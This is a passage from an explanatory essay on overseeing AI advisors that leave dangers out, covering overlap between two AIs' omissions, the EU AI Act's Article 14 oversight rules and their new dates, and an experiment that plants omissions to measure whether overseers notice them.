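Institutions can buy a second advisor to check the first, but whether this helps depends on why the first one left something out. If the designers didn't give the embankment a column, another company's tool might show it. If the embankment has no sensors, two tools that use the same sensor data will both miss it. Language models may also share habits from training, such as listing general risks like privacy and bias. In Terwiesch and colleagues' comparison of product ideas, however, ideas pooled from four companies' models were nearly as varied as those from a group of students.

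Before an institution pays for a second AI, it can measure how much the two AIs' omissions overlap. It could collect 100 dangers from past incidents and record which ones each AI fails to mention. Suppose each misses 20. If their omissions were unrelated, about four dangers would be missed by both, so the second AI would catch about 16 of the 20 that the first missed. If they missed 15 of the same dangers, the second would catch only five.

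Institutions can roughly estimate how many dangers two AIs have both missed by comparing their lists, using a calculation similar to the one ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one AI lists 20 real dangers, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first AI found 10 of the second one's 15, or two-thirds. If its 20 dangers are also two-thirds of all the dangers, there are 30 in total. Together the AIs have found 25, so about five are still missing.

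This works only if the two lists are independent. If both AIs tend to find the same easy dangers, 14 might appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 20 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 21, and the AIs have already found 21 between them. The lists would look complete because the AIs find the same dangers. A list from the engineers or the villagers would make a better second list.

### What European law requires

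The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that part of the EU's AI Act, sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system involves. The system's provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
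- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

When certain systems identify someone remotely, such as by their face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) set new dates for the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

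One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards to follow. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

Article 14 doesn't mention outcomes that a system leaves out, but it arguably covers them. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a flood model's omission of an embankment is surely a limitation that an overseer should understand. But most of the specific requirements concern the system's output, and the official can't interpret or reverse a forecast that the tool never made. The article also describes automation bias as relying too much on the output, and it is debatable whether that includes being reassured by an empty column.

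A provider could perhaps comply by stating in the manual that the tool forecasts only river levels and water supplies. The official would then know that the tool leaves out everything else, but would not know which of the omitted things could flood a village.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The embankment illustrates the role of context, since the company that sells the software may never visit the valley, while the authority that uses it could send someone there at short notice.

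Regulators could also test whether oversight works instead of checking whether the manual exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses such empirical evaluations. Working conditions would affect the result. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. An overseer working at that speed has little time to consider what is missing. The participants also had a sample solution to check against, which the reservoir official doesn't have.

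### Planting an omission and counting who notices

Researchers could test all of these safeguards in the same way, by deliberately removing a known danger from an advisor's output:

1. They collect past cases in which something went badly wrong, and in which a careful person could have found a clue beforehand. For the embankment, this might be a villager's letter in the files.
2. They prepare two versions of the advisor's output for each case, one that includes the danger and one that leaves it out.
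3. They randomly assign overseers to work with no advisor, with the complete advisor, with the incomplete advisor, or with the incomplete advisor and one safeguard, such as a reverse stress test.
4. They ask each overseer what could go wrong, then record whether she names the danger, looks for more information and changes her decision.

RAND's proposed metrics count the people who have the power to decide, while this test measures what those people notice. Suppose 20% of overseers with no advisor name the danger, compared with 5% of those with the incomplete advisor and 15% of those who have the incomplete advisor and also run a reverse stress test. The incomplete advisor would then have lowered the chance of noticing the danger by 15 percentage points, and the reverse stress test would have restored 10 of them. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of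 detecting the reverse stress test's effect. The group with the complete advisor shows whether people take the danger seriously when the advisor mentions it.

The researchers also have to count false alarms. Otherwise, the best safeguard would be one that makes everybody list every disaster they can think of. At the reservoir, a safeguard that raises the chance of noticing the embankment by ten percentage points is worth 10% of $6 million, or $600,000 per storm. It is still worth having if it also leads to three pointless inspections at $100,000 each, but not if it leads to seven.

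Overseers who expect a trick will search harder in a test than they would at work, so most test cases should have nothing important missing. The test also has to use old cases or a simulator, because hiding a real danger from someone making a real decision could get people killed.

The flight-simulator experiment with the crowded airport was fairly close to this design, but its groups were small and it compared ways of giving AI support, not methods for finding omissions. The pilots also knew what information the AI used, which gave them more warning of possible omissions than many overseers get.

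Researchers can plant only dangers they already know about, so a safeguard that works on those may do worse on dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people who know nothing about the safeguards to choose the dangers. Those people could draw on records of near misses, which include events that surprised the people in charge at the time.
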